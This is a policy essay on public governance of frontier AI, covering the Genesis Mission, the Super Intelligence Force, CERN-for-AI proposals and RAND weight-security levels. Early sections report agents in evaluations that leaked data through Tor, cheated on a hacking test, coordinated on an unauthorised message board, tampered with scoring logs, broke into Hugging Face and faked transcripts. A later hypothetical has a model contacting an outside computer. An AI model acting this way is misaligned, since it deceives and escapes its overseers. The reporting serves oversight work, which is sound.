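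On the morning of 28 July, general monitoring by the institute's security team flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and staff stopped every run within an hour. But the activity had begun three days earlier, and nobody had been watching the agents as they worked. The institute is now adding live monitoring and will require staff to justify internet access each time. It already had tighter network controls on its other evaluations.

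The lapse is a serious mark against a civilian evaluator, but it does not show that civilians are worse at this than anyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic, with far more money, reported similar failures in the same months. The incident shows that data could leave one of the institute's test machines before anyone noticed. It was not a theft, so it does not show whether the institute could guard a model's weights. A public body that tests dangerous models needs to keep secrets and contain the agents it tests, and vetting staff did nothing to contain the agents.

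### METR's investigation at OpenAI

The institute wrote the main account of its own failure, whereas OpenAI let outsiders examine one of its failures, the break-in at Hugging Face earlier that July. Two employees of the non-profit METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, carried out the investigation. They report in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that they spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They published on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack, and METR took no payment.

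OpenAI had been running about 1,200 agents in separate test environments on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the report, writes that the agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours. They then spent days working together to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with its logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

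OpenAI first reported that its agents broke in to steal the test's solutions, as The Decoder describes. The outside investigators concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the scoring worked. This matters for prevention, because hiding the answers more carefully would not stop agents that are trying to fool the scorer. The investigators also found that 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined were fake, so anyone who had only read the agents' records would have been misled.

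The investigators were not fully independent, because OpenAI decided which dates were in scope, controlled access to its offices and could redact the report. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. Critics objected that OpenAI had imposed restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. Six days was also very little time to review 70,000 messages. The week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, well before the investigators' report appeared, METR urged companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's findings.

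AISI plans to have METR review AISI's July incident, although the two had not settled the review's scope when AISI announced it. The British government has also set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate AI agents that go out of control, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. The unit could perhaps demand records that a non-profit like METR has to request. But it would answer to the same government as AISI, so an outside review would still be useful when AISI is at fault.

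## The Genesis Mission and the choice of other lead agencies

Britain began its national work on AI in a science ministry, while President Trump chose other agencies to lead the work in the United States. On 24 November 2025 he put the Energy Department in charge of the Genesis Mission, a national programme to apply AI to scientific research. In October 2026 he asked the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies, to lead the government's response to the risks of advanced AI. NSF leads neither effort. OSTP coordinates the Genesis Mission and has a smaller role in the response to AI risks.

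### The executive order on Genesis

Trump compared the programme to the Manhattan Project in Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). Section 2 splits the leadership between the Secretary of Energy and the President's science adviser. The Secretary carries out the mission within his department and may choose a political appointee to run it day to day. The science adviser provides "general leadership", mainly by coordinating other agencies and issuing guidance. Michael Kratsios is both the science adviser and OSTP's director, so this is in practice OSTP's role, although the order names neither OSTP nor NSF.

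Section 3 requires the Secretary to "establish and operate" a computing system called the American Science and Security Platform. The platform is to combine supercomputers, secure cloud services, scientific data, robotic laboratories, AI agents, and models for particular sciences. It must meet federal rules on classification, supply chains and cybersecurity. NSF would probably have needed to hire an operator to run much of it.

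Under Section 4, the Energy Department proposes at least 20 scientific challenges in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. The science adviser works with other agencies to expand the list.

Under Section 5, the science adviser coordinates funding calls, prizes and fellowships across the government. For work with outside partners, the Secretary must write standard agreements for sharing data and models, decide who owns inventions, and apply "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" to anyone who wants to use the platform.

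The order mentions publication only in Section 6, which lists "publications" among the results the Secretary must report each year. It neither requires researchers to publish nor forbids it, so existing policy presumably applies. Under NSDD-189, a Genesis paper on battery materials should stay unrestricted unless the government has classified the work. The order is more cautious about models, providing for sharing agreements and protection of trade secrets, whereas NSF required Ai2 to release everything.

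The order also set deadlines, which fall on these dates:

| Days after the order | Date | What had to happen |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 23 January 2026 | The Secretary lists at least 20 challenges |
| 90 | 22 February 2026 | He identifies available computing, storage and networks |
| 120 | 24 March 2026 | He chooses the first data and models, and plans how to add more data securely |
| 240 | 22 July 2026 | He reviews laboratories that could run experiments under AI direction |
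| 270 | 21 August 2026 | He seeks to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |
| 1 year | 24 November 2026 | He sends the President the first annual report |

These dates are tight for a project of this size, but by the last technical deadline the department only has to attempt a demonstration, and only if money is available. The annual report goes to the President through the science adviser and OMB. The order does not require anyone outside the government to evaluate the programme, or the department to test its models for dangerous abilities.

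### The first year

Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs Genesis. According to El País's *Darío Gil, el español al frente del mayor programa científico de Trump* (2026), he spent 22 years at IBM, where he became head of research, and was leading NSF's governing board when Trump picked him in January 2025. He took office almost a year later, but Genesis has had a confirmed leader since then, while NSF has had only an acting one.

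In March 2026 the department offered $293 million for teams from national laboratories, universities and companies to work on the challenges, as Liu (2026) reported in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. In July it announced that it had chosen 278 projects. By November Gil put the total at 297, selected from more than 5,000 proposals, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. At most about 6 per cent of proposals succeeded, compared with 19 per cent at NSF. In October the department announced $159 million for twelve larger projects, or about $13 million each.

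The department went from the call to the first selections in less than five months, while NSF normally takes about nine months for the same steps. Because the two agencies were doing much the same job, this comparison is better evidence of a difference in speed than one between NSF and an AI company. It provides little evidence about the quality of the choices, though, and awards still have to be signed after the selections are announced.

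The projects cover energy, health, space, national security and the physical sciences, and there is at least one in every state. Teams usually own what they invent, and the government gets the right to use it. One of the researchers, Yale biologist Farren Isaacs, uses AI to design synthetic genomes for possible use in medicine, farming and industry.

Other agencies joined in July. EIN Presswire's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), a copy of a White House statement, describes a programme "led by the White House" in which more than 15 agencies contribute grants, funding calls, data and research facilities. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* calls it "Department of Energy-led". The second description seems more accurate, since the department runs the platform and picked the projects, though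 OSTP brought in the other agencies. Congress had not approved that much new money for Genesis, so much of the $5 billion is probably money that agencies already had and have now assigned to AI.

Companies and other partners have pledged another $2.5 billion, mostly as computing time and access to AI models. Companies gave NAIRR the same kind of support on a much smaller scale, and these pledges leave Genesis just as dependent on its donors. The cash value of such gifts also depends on the prices the donors set.

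Gil wants Genesis to double the productivity of American research, public and private, within a decade. The country spends about $1 trillion a year on research, but there is no agreed way to measure what that spending produces. MeriTalk reports that Gil and two laboratory directors declined to define success by any single result. That is sensible for a programme spread over so many fields, but it means Congress cannot check progress as easily as NIH could in the genome project.

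### The dispute over money

For fiscal year 2027, the White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. Both chambers rejected the request. A Senate committee's November draft would allow about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work in three of the department's offices. The two figures cover different sets of offices, so the gap between them only roughly measures the disagreement. Even the lower figure is about fifteen times what Congress set aside for the NAIRR pilot in 2026.

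In late November, Congress had still not settled the budget, and the stopgap law was due to expire on 11 December. Gil told FedScoop that lack of money was limiting the programme's impact and that he had "no bigger priority in my life than Congress".

Some scientists suspect that Genesis is taking money from other research. Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting funds when Zhang (2026) interviewed him for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. The suspicion is understandable, since an agency that expands one programme without a larger budget usually has to hold back another. Isaacs, a researcher, told Riddle (2026) in *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science* that he learned in January that a federal programme whose grant he hoped to renew was ending. He then applied to Genesis, which suited him because his laboratory already developed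 AI. A colleague whose work had no use for AI would not have had that option. His case doesn't prove diversion, because he did not say that the cancelled programme's money went to Genesis.

Asad Ramzanali, OSTP's chief of staff under President Biden, welcomed the $293 million but worried about the President's proposed cut to NSF. He told Liu that the Energy Department and NSF play different roles and that the country needs both, partly because future advances in AI may come from mathematicians, biologists and cognitive scientists. NSF also describes its work as complementary to the department's, which is hard to reconcile with the administration's budget request.

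### AI for science, not a frontier model

Genesis is mainly a programme for using AI, despite the comparison with the Manhattan Project. The order calls for models specialised in particular sciences and for agents that can plan and run experiments. Gil complained in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* that people focus too much on the AI, when the point is "AI for something — for science, for engineering".

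Genesis relies on companies for the most capable general models. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, AMD and NVIDIA among the mission's partners. A team might use a company's model to propose a new material, simulate it on a government supercomputer and then have a robot make a sample. The results could be valuable, but the company would still control the model that proposed the material.

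The department may develop some models of its own. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) lists an August 2026 call for applications for a Genesis Open Models Initiative. The platform must also be able to support "large-scale model training", so a later president could use it to train a frontier model. Gil has said that the government lacks enough supercomputers for AI, so such a project would probably need a lot of new equipment first.

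Genesis is weak evidence about who should lead an effort to build frontier AI, because the administration has left that work to companies. It is stronger evidence of whom the White House trusts to run a large AI programme within the government.

### The Energy Department and NSF compared

The Energy Department is a civilian body that designs and maintains nuclear weapons. It inherited its laboratories and its weapons work from the Atomic Energy Commission, through a short-lived agency in the 1970s. Scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia still work on warheads under the secrecy law that Congress passed for the Commission. At the department's open laboratories, university researchers can use X-ray sources and supercomputers without charge if they intend to publish. The department can thus run open and secret science side by side, often on successors to the same computers, and staff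 move between the two.

The Energy Department has a large advantage over NSF in operational capacity. It has 17 national laboratories, and El País reports that 40,000 scientists work under Gil's direction, though the three weapons laboratories report to a different part of the department. Contractors run nearly all of the laboratories, including Argonne, which the University of Chicago manages. NSF also works through outside operators. But the Energy Department owns its sites and has long-term contracts with their operators, so it can assign a laboratory a new task without an open competition, while NSF usually has to find a university that wants the job.

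The department's record on large projects is uneven. Congress's auditors have listed its contract management as high-risk since 1990, mainly because of delays and overspending on weapons facilities and nuclear clean-up. They removed its science office from that listing in 2009. An AI laboratory would have a better chance of succeeding under the science office, provided it could avoid the weapons side's construction problems.

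The department starts well ahead of NSF on security. It has guarded sites, cleared staff, classified networks and counterintelligence officers. Gil told FedScoop that Genesis teams use AI to attack their own systems and then fix the weaknesses they find. These measures don't guarantee security. In 2000 Los Alamos lost track of two hard drives containing nuclear weapons data, and searchers later found them behind a photocopier. Genesis also has hundreds of teams and many corporate partners, so most of its work will take place outside the guarded sites. The department would have to keep the weights of a dangerous model away from that wider network.

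Its laboratories are less suited to outside scrutiny. Jeannot, a computer scientist at the French institute Inria, argues in *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) that national security and industrial competition, rather than scientists, set the priorities of Genesis. He also fears that AI systems will produce results faster than reviewers can check them, and that one mistake could spread through a chain of automated experiments. The first complaint applies to most large government programmes, and Truman would have replied that elected officials should set priorities. The second is more serious for Genesis because the mission is meant to speed up research and the order makes no provision for extra reviewers.

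NSF can draw on a wider range of critics than the Energy Department can. It supports mathematics, computer science, biology and, for now, the social sciences, while the department concentrates on physics, materials, energy and computing, with some biology dating back to its early work on the human genome. The department's weapons staff cannot publish much of what they know, and many foreign researchers cannot get a clearance. A university team with an NSF grant would also find it easier to report a fault in a government model than would a laboratory whose contract depends on the department that built the model.

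If the aim were to build and guard one powerful model, the Energy Department would be the stronger choice. It could gain some of NSF's strengths by paying university groups to examine the model under structured access, but those groups would be more independent if NSF, or another body with no stake in the model, chose and paid them.

### What OSTP asked for

OSTP set out its own plans on 21 July 2026 in Kratsios's report *Science: A New Golden Age*. The White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026) calls the report the first comprehensive rethinking of American science policy since Vannevar Bush's 1945 report. Kratsios told Congress he wanted to renew Bush's intentions. He described Genesis as the "central hub" through which the whole government would use AI to change how scientists work.

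The report criticises the institutions that Bush's system favoured. According to *White House Calls for Science Funding Shake-Up* (McKenzie, 2026), it suggests that American research depends too heavily on elite universities and fails individual scientists with bold ideas. Skinner, writing for SSTI, which promotes regional technology development, adds that OSTP prefers flexible teams from several organisations to permanent university centres. Eos, a magazine for earth and space scientists, summarises the plan as more money for AI, closer ties with industry and a complete rebuilding of how the government funds science.

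Some of this would help an NSF-led AI effort. Flexible teams could move faster than a new university centre, and NSF's X-Labs programme already supports similar teams. But NSF has relied on university centres for almost all of its large computing projects, from NSFNET to the NAIRR Operations Center. OSTP would be asking NSF to lead while discouraging the kind of partner NSF knows best.

Patrick McCray, a historian of science, told Riddle about another difference from 1945. President Roosevelt had asked Bush about fighting disease and improving lives. McCray found much less about those goals in Trump's request to Kratsios, and more about getting ahead of other countries.

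OSTP relied on a companion memorandum about research priorities for fiscal year 2028, which Kratsios signed with OMB's director, Russell Vought, rather than asking for laboratories or a large budget of its own. The University of Washington's *OSTP Releases “Science: A New Golden Age” Report* (2026) explains that research agencies had 90 days, until about 19 October, to submit plans for carrying out the recommendations, and had to reflect them in their budget proposals. OMB's signature probably matters more to the agencies than OSTP's, because OMB decides what goes into the President's budget. OSTP can set the direction of a national effort this way, but its slow work on pathogen research suggests that it would struggle to manage one.

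### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group to coordinate policy on advanced AI, after a meeting with the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). He chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, to lead it. The group held its first meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

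Clayton has three deputies. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* describes the committees they lead:

- Emil Michael, the Defense Department's head of research and engineering, is responsible for how companies report hacks and other incidents and how the government responds.
- Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, covers critical infrastructure.
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), covers law enforcement and responsibility for harm.

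Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The outside participants are David Sacks, the President's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, who reaffirmed the policy of open fundamental research in 2001. An intelligence chief heads the force alongside officials from defence and regulation, and none of the four leaders runs a science agency.

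The Force has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Counting from the first meeting, the report is due on 12 February 2027. It should cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. Under its charter, the Force is reportedly also to consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round their models' safeguards. The members did not discuss new laws at their first meeting, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. They agreed to develop ways for companies to give early warnings, and to oversee a voluntary accord under which companies hire outside auditors.

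OSTP's clearest role is in the study of risks. The Force asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of outside advisers, to evaluate dangers including cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control over models. Sacks will lead the study. He and Kratsios co-chair PCAST, as the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported when Trump named the panel's members. Through Kratsios, OSTP helps lead the body that advises the Force, but it holds none of the Force's top posts.

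PCAST could provide the outside scrutiny the Force lacks, but its membership makes this less likely. Every such council since 2001 has had at least ten academic researchers, except those Trump appointed, according to Scientific American. An observer quoted there described the current members as mostly billionaires and technology executives. They know the industry well, and some may lose money if the panel recommends strict rules. Britain's AI Security Institute also hires from AI companies, but its staff test the models themselves.

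There are good reasons to involve an intelligence chief. Clayton can see secret reports about foreign attempts to steal models, and companies may tell him about weaknesses that they would not want a university panel to publish. He also wants to develop oversight through dialogue and has pointed to how financial regulators manage risk. The Force also started quickly, meeting eleven days after Trump announced it, but writing rules is much harder than holding a meeting. Curi (2026) wrote in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the group would first have to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

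The Force's powers come almost entirely from the agencies that its members lead. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. The Justice Department has since created a task force to coordinate its AI cases and act as its main contact with the Force, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Force had no lasting strategy with authority from Congress. The objection has some weight, since the White House set up the Force for only 120 days and a president can create or end such a body by announcement.

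## Proposals for an open civilian AI laboratory

The Trump administration has left building frontier models to companies. Some researchers want a public civilian laboratory to build them instead, and they usually call it a "CERN for AI", after the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. Such a laboratory would apply open-science methods to the most powerful systems themselves, as well as to research about them.

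### What CERN's convention requires

Twelve European states signed CERN's convention in 1953. Under it, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements", and its results must be "published or otherwise made generally available". The convention makes no exception for dangerous results, whereas NSDD-189 lets an American agency classify research when national security requires it.

CERN's rule that experimental results must be published carries little risk because nobody can do much harm with a measurement of a particle's mass. An AI laboratory under the same rule might have to publish the weights of a dangerous model, since a trained model is arguably an experimental result. CERN's funding arrangement would be better to copy. Its founding members committed themselves for at least seven years, a promise that an American agency funded by yearly appropriations cannot make.

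### A European laboratory

In *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose a European laboratory for trustworthy general-purpose AI. The laboratory would study how models work, train large ones, apply them to problems such as managing power grids, and develop hardware. At least a quarter of its computing and staff budget would go to basic research, because funding might otherwise shift to work with quicker results. Its models would not have to match the best American ones at first, but the laboratory should eventually be able to advance the frontier.

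The founding members would be the EU countries, the other members of the European Economic Area, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could join as partial members, without votes or access to sensitive work.

The plan would cost €30–35 billion over three years, of which about €25 billion would pay for data centres. Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that €400 million buys and connects about 5,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips. At that rate, €25 billion would pay for roughly 310,000. When they wrote, OpenAI was building clusters of over 100,000 such chips, so the laboratory would have been a serious competitor. Companies have since raised their spending a great deal. Four American companies planned to invest $725 billion in 2026 alone, and the plan's annual spending on data centres would be little more than 1 per cent of that.

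Each research programme would have a director with wide freedom to hire people and award grants. Directors would first spend three months defending their plans to independent experts, and the programmes would then last five to seven years. Many programmes would work through universities and companies across the member countries. Research that could help attackers would almost always go to in-house teams in a secure facility, with very little outside collaboration.

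A board of politicians from the member countries would appoint the executive director and approve major releases, with votes partly weighted by what each country pays. Two groups of independent experts would report to this board. The Mission Alignment Board would check whether the laboratory kept to its purpose and publish parts of its audits. The Scaling and Deployment Board would audit safety and security and advise on which models to release. Companies could advise but not vote. The plan would require much more outside scrutiny than the executive order on the Genesis Mission does.

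The laboratory would start by publishing its models' weights. If a later model was too dangerous to publish, the laboratory would license the weights to approved companies in return for research funding. It would keep the most dangerous models on its own computers and sell access to them. Licensing weakens security because every company with a copy of the weights has to guard it. Earning money only from models it judged too dangerous to give away would also give the laboratory a financial reason to judge models dangerous.

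### A merger of existing projects

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, sketches a larger project that he would like the United States to lead. He wants companies and countries to merge their frontier work into one civilian effort, possibly spread over several sites, that would eventually become the world's leading AI developer.

The members would first design chips and data centres that resist theft and tampering, because a thief could otherwise take whatever they achieved together. They would then cooperate on safety research, test one another's models and agree on how much risk to accept. They would wait until this was done before pooling their computing power and training methods to build AI well beyond human ability, which Brundage considers the most dangerous step. Finally, they would share the benefits around the world, partly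 by publishing weaker models.

The early members would include the United States, its closest intelligence allies and countries that supply the chip industry, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Brundage also wants some partnership with the EU and thinks the project would soon have to address the question of China. Companies would contribute computing power in rounds. One might commit 1 per cent of its chips, a second might match it, and the first might then go to 3 per cent. Some pledges would take effect only once enough others had signed, so nobody would have to take a large risk alone.

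Brundage gives no budget and does not decide whether the project should be a government agency, an international body or a non-profit organisation. If NSF led the American part, it would need an outside operator.

He would concentrate the computing but share control of it. Governments and the public would help set the rules for the models' behaviour, and the riskiest decisions would need approval from a wide range of members. Randomly chosen citizens might make some decisions, so that a country with its own secret AI project could not use its vote to slow the others down.

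Brundage defines the project as civilian but is unsure whether to exclude all military work, since he can imagine including defensive projects. The project would keep its best models' weights secret, and perhaps divide its training methods among separate teams so that no one person could leak them all. But it would publish its security plans and debate its risk limits in public, and outside scientists could study the best models on site or through special interfaces. Both designs therefore follow CERN's example of pooling resources more closely than its rule on publication.

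### Would openness make the laboratory safer?

Supporters of an open laboratory think that it would be safer than a secret one, as well as fairer. Their argument has four steps:

1. More people can examine an open laboratory's work.
2. More examiners find more errors, and find them sooner.
3. Openness stops a few people from gaining too much power over the technology.
4. Rivals fear an open project less, so they have less reason to race it.

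Publication lets more people examine the work, though few could afford to repeat it. Many of the best examiners work for rival developers, which is why Brundage wants companies to test one another's models. These examiners need access to the models more than they need publication, and structured access can meet much of that need.

Outsiders do find errors, as they did in the knapsack cipher and in Ai2's models, but finding an error makes people safer only if someone can then correct it. Nobody can correct every published copy of a model's weights, so the second step is sound for methods and tests but not for the weights of a dangerous model.

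The claim about power is harder to defend, because a CERN for AI would concentrate talent and computing in one organisation. Brundage admits that a badly designed project could make the concentration of power much worse. Publishing weights would let more people use a model, mainly those with enough chips, but would give them no say in what the laboratory built next. Openness about decisions would do more to limit the power of the laboratory's leaders. The laboratory could publish its audits, protect whistleblowers and state who can change a model's behaviour.

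The step about rivals is the weakest. Brundage plausibly argues that other countries could mistake a secretive security programme for an attempt to race ahead, but both designs include secret work. A foreign government cannot tell from the laboratory's papers what is happening in the secure building, so it would probably want inspections as well. Dividing knowledge among separate teams also leaves fewer insiders who can vouch for the whole project, and Brundage concedes that this might make it impossible to win outsiders' trust.

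### The case for a secured government project

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known arguments for a secure government AI project. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the US government will take charge of frontier AI by 2027 or 2028 and move a few hundred researchers to a secure site. The AI companies might work for the government much as Boeing works for the Defense Department. He thinks plans for "a public cloud with a few hundred million in compute for academics", much like NAIRR, badly misjudge what is coming.

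Leopold Aschenbrenner believes that AI much smarter than people would decide wars, so a lead of a few months could matter enormously. He argues that if the United States published everything, China could use American advances, build more data centres and take less care over safety, and terrorists and hostile states would get the same systems. Theft would have much the same effect, and a thief would not be bound by the developer's safety precautions. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he writes that AI companies could barely keep out amateur hackers. He concludes that only a government can protect a model's weights from a determined foreign intelligence service, and that only a government should command such a powerful weapon.

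This is a strong case if AI can give one country a decisive advantage and if stolen model weights are enough to gain it. It is less convincing about how well a secret project would be run. Aschenbrenner recalls that the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for his first $6,000 of government money for atomic research, and that Szilard thought government slowness had delayed the bomb project by at least a year. He is not confident that the government would do better this time, only that start-up companies would do worse. He also leaves open how the project's checks and balances would work. If a closed team misread an ambiguous safety test, few outsiders would be able to correct it.

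A government site would not be secure from the start either. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that parts from existing supply chains could let China spy on the data centres or sabotage them, and that moving production to the United States would take years. It treats this as a reason to add safeguards, not to abandon a national project.

The American research organisation RAND (2024) makes a narrower case for protecting weights. Google reportedly spent nearly $200 million on training its Gemini Ultra model. RAND estimates that someone who steals a model can run it for less than half a cent per thousand tokens, without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, including stolen passwords, bribery and armed break-ins. But RAND thinks the decision to publish a model should depend on its risks, and it sees no point in guarding copies of weights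 that are already public.

A second RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reports that between 2012 and 2023 better training methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief with enough chips and engineers could use stolen methods to build better models for years, while stolen weights would provide only one model. This is a serious objection to publishing every method. But methods are also very hard to keep secret, because a researcher can reveal one in a conference talk or a conversation at a party.

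### RAND's security levels

RAND defines five security levels by the kind of attacker that a site could probably stop:

| Level | Attacker | Attacker's resources, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
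| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

Disloyal employees have far less money than a criminal group, but they are already inside the laboratory. RAND expects only that a laboratory at security level 5 could plausibly claim to stop most attacks.

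A laboratory protects training methods at level 2 by encrypting its devices, training its staff in security and sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At level 3 it also bans personal devices from AI research and monitors employees for unusual behaviour. Levels 4 and 5 require shielded rooms, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communications. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that a laboratory could do all of this without government help.

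An ordinary university computing centre could plausibly meet level 2, since most of the measures are good practice and cost little. Some of the European centres that intruders broke into in 2020 probably did not meet it. Level 3 would be difficult on a campus where students come and go with their own laptops, but a university could manage it in a separate building with its own network and staff. A level 4 site would resemble Los Alamos more than a campus.

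Companies may not be far ahead on security. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were completing level 2 and moving on to level 3. Neither level would stop a serious attempt by a foreign intelligence service.

*Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that security strong enough to stop the most capable states would greatly slow all work, including safety research. It adds that an attacker could cause a catastrophe by sabotaging a model without stealing it.

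### Limits, bureaucracy, racing and resources

People who want binding international limits on AI may regard a shared laboratory as a distraction. Diplomats have limited time, and governments that had spent billions on a laboratory would be reluctant to cap what it could build. Brundage answers that countries could negotiate arms-control agreements alongside the project. The laboratory's work on chips with location trackers and tamper-proof identifiers would also make such agreements easier to enforce. That is a good reason to develop the chips, but governments could do so without the laboratory. Brundage also accepts that his plan could fail as the Baruch Plan did in 1946, when the Soviet Union rejected an American proposal for international control of atomic energy.

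Brundage admits that the laboratory might also become a slow bureaucracy. Petropoulos and colleagues would avoid a new treaty by using an existing type of EU body, the Joint Undertaking. EuroHPC, which runs Europe's shared supercomputers, took this form and began work ten months after officials proposed it. But EU auditors found that it still had only 36 staff in 2023 because it struggled to recruit specialists, so setting up the legal body quickly does not guarantee a working laboratory.

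Capture is a related danger. Member countries might steer money to their own companies, or intelligence agencies might come to dominate the project if it relied on them for security. Petropoulos and colleagues propose limiting politicians to major strategic decisions. Events at NSF since 2025 suggest that such a rule needs to be written into law.

Another worry is that a public laboratory would add a competitor to the race. This applies most to the European design, which is supposed to strengthen Europe's economy from the start. Its supporters hope that strict safety rules would set an example for companies. Brundage wants to reduce the number of competitors by merging them, but his project would be an additional competitor until most of the leading companies joined. He also expects AI to advance faster once the members pool their resources. A project with a large lead could pause to fix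 safety problems, but only while everyone else stayed behind.

Finally, companies already have most of the talent and computing power. Talent may be the smaller problem, since the AI Security Institute has hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. On computing, Petropoulos and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a newcomer with modest resources can succeed, but DeepSeek's widely reported figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run of one model. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put its hardware spending at well over $500 million.

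Brundage would rather have the companies inside the project, though he suspects that they would need special permission under competition law. He thinks they might join to avoid harsher regulation or nationalisation, or to win government business. However, a company that is winning the race would have less reason to share its lead.

### Tiered openness

Under tiered openness, a laboratory decides result by result what to publish. It secures the weights of dangerous models and any dangerous findings, and it publishes its methods, evaluations and incident reports. Both designs include a version of this. Even Aschenbrenner, in Situational Awareness, expects that open models a couple of years behind the frontier will spread the technology's benefits. Much of the remaining disagreement is about training methods and how old a model must be before its weights are safe to release.

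RAND's security levels fit this approach, because a laboratory can protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2. Strong protection is more practical for weights than for ideas that researchers discuss every day, because weights are very large files that can stay in one place and few people need to copy them. A method that made dangerous models much cheaper to build would need the same protection as the weights. Under NSDD-189, an American agency would probably have to classify the secure part of the laboratory from the start and let officials clear results for release.

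Suppose an in-house team at the European laboratory discovers a cheap way to retrain a large model so that it no longer refuses to help with cyberattacks. The retrained model completes 40 per cent of a set of attack tasks, up from 5 per cent. During one test it also contacts a computer outside the laboratory. The officials and boards that Petropoulos and colleagues propose could divide the decisions like this:

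| Part of the result | Who decides | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The retrained weights | Director of security | They stay in the secure building, or staff delete them |
| The retraining method | Executive director, on the Scaling and Deployment Board's advice | Developers of similar models receive it in confidence and work on a defence |
| The test scores | Programme director, after a security check | The laboratory publishes them without the attack tasks |
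| The contact with an outside computer | Mission Alignment Board | The laboratory publishes a report by a fixed deadline |

This sorting could fail in several ways. The team might regard the discovery as routine safety research and never refer it to anyone, or a member might describe it at a conference first. The scores might reveal too much, because other researchers could learn from them that cheap retraining works. Managers might withhold the scores to protect a model that the laboratory licenses for money. And if someone steals the retrained weights before anyone meets to discuss them, the decision about publication comes too late, as it did with the bird flu viruses.

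Even careful reviewers would make mistakes. If they sorted 1,000 results a year, of which 20 were dangerous, and judged 95 per cent of each kind correctly, they would publish one dangerous result and withhold 49 harmless ones. An independent panel that reviewed withheld results every year could release most of the 49, but nobody could withdraw the dangerous one once it was published.
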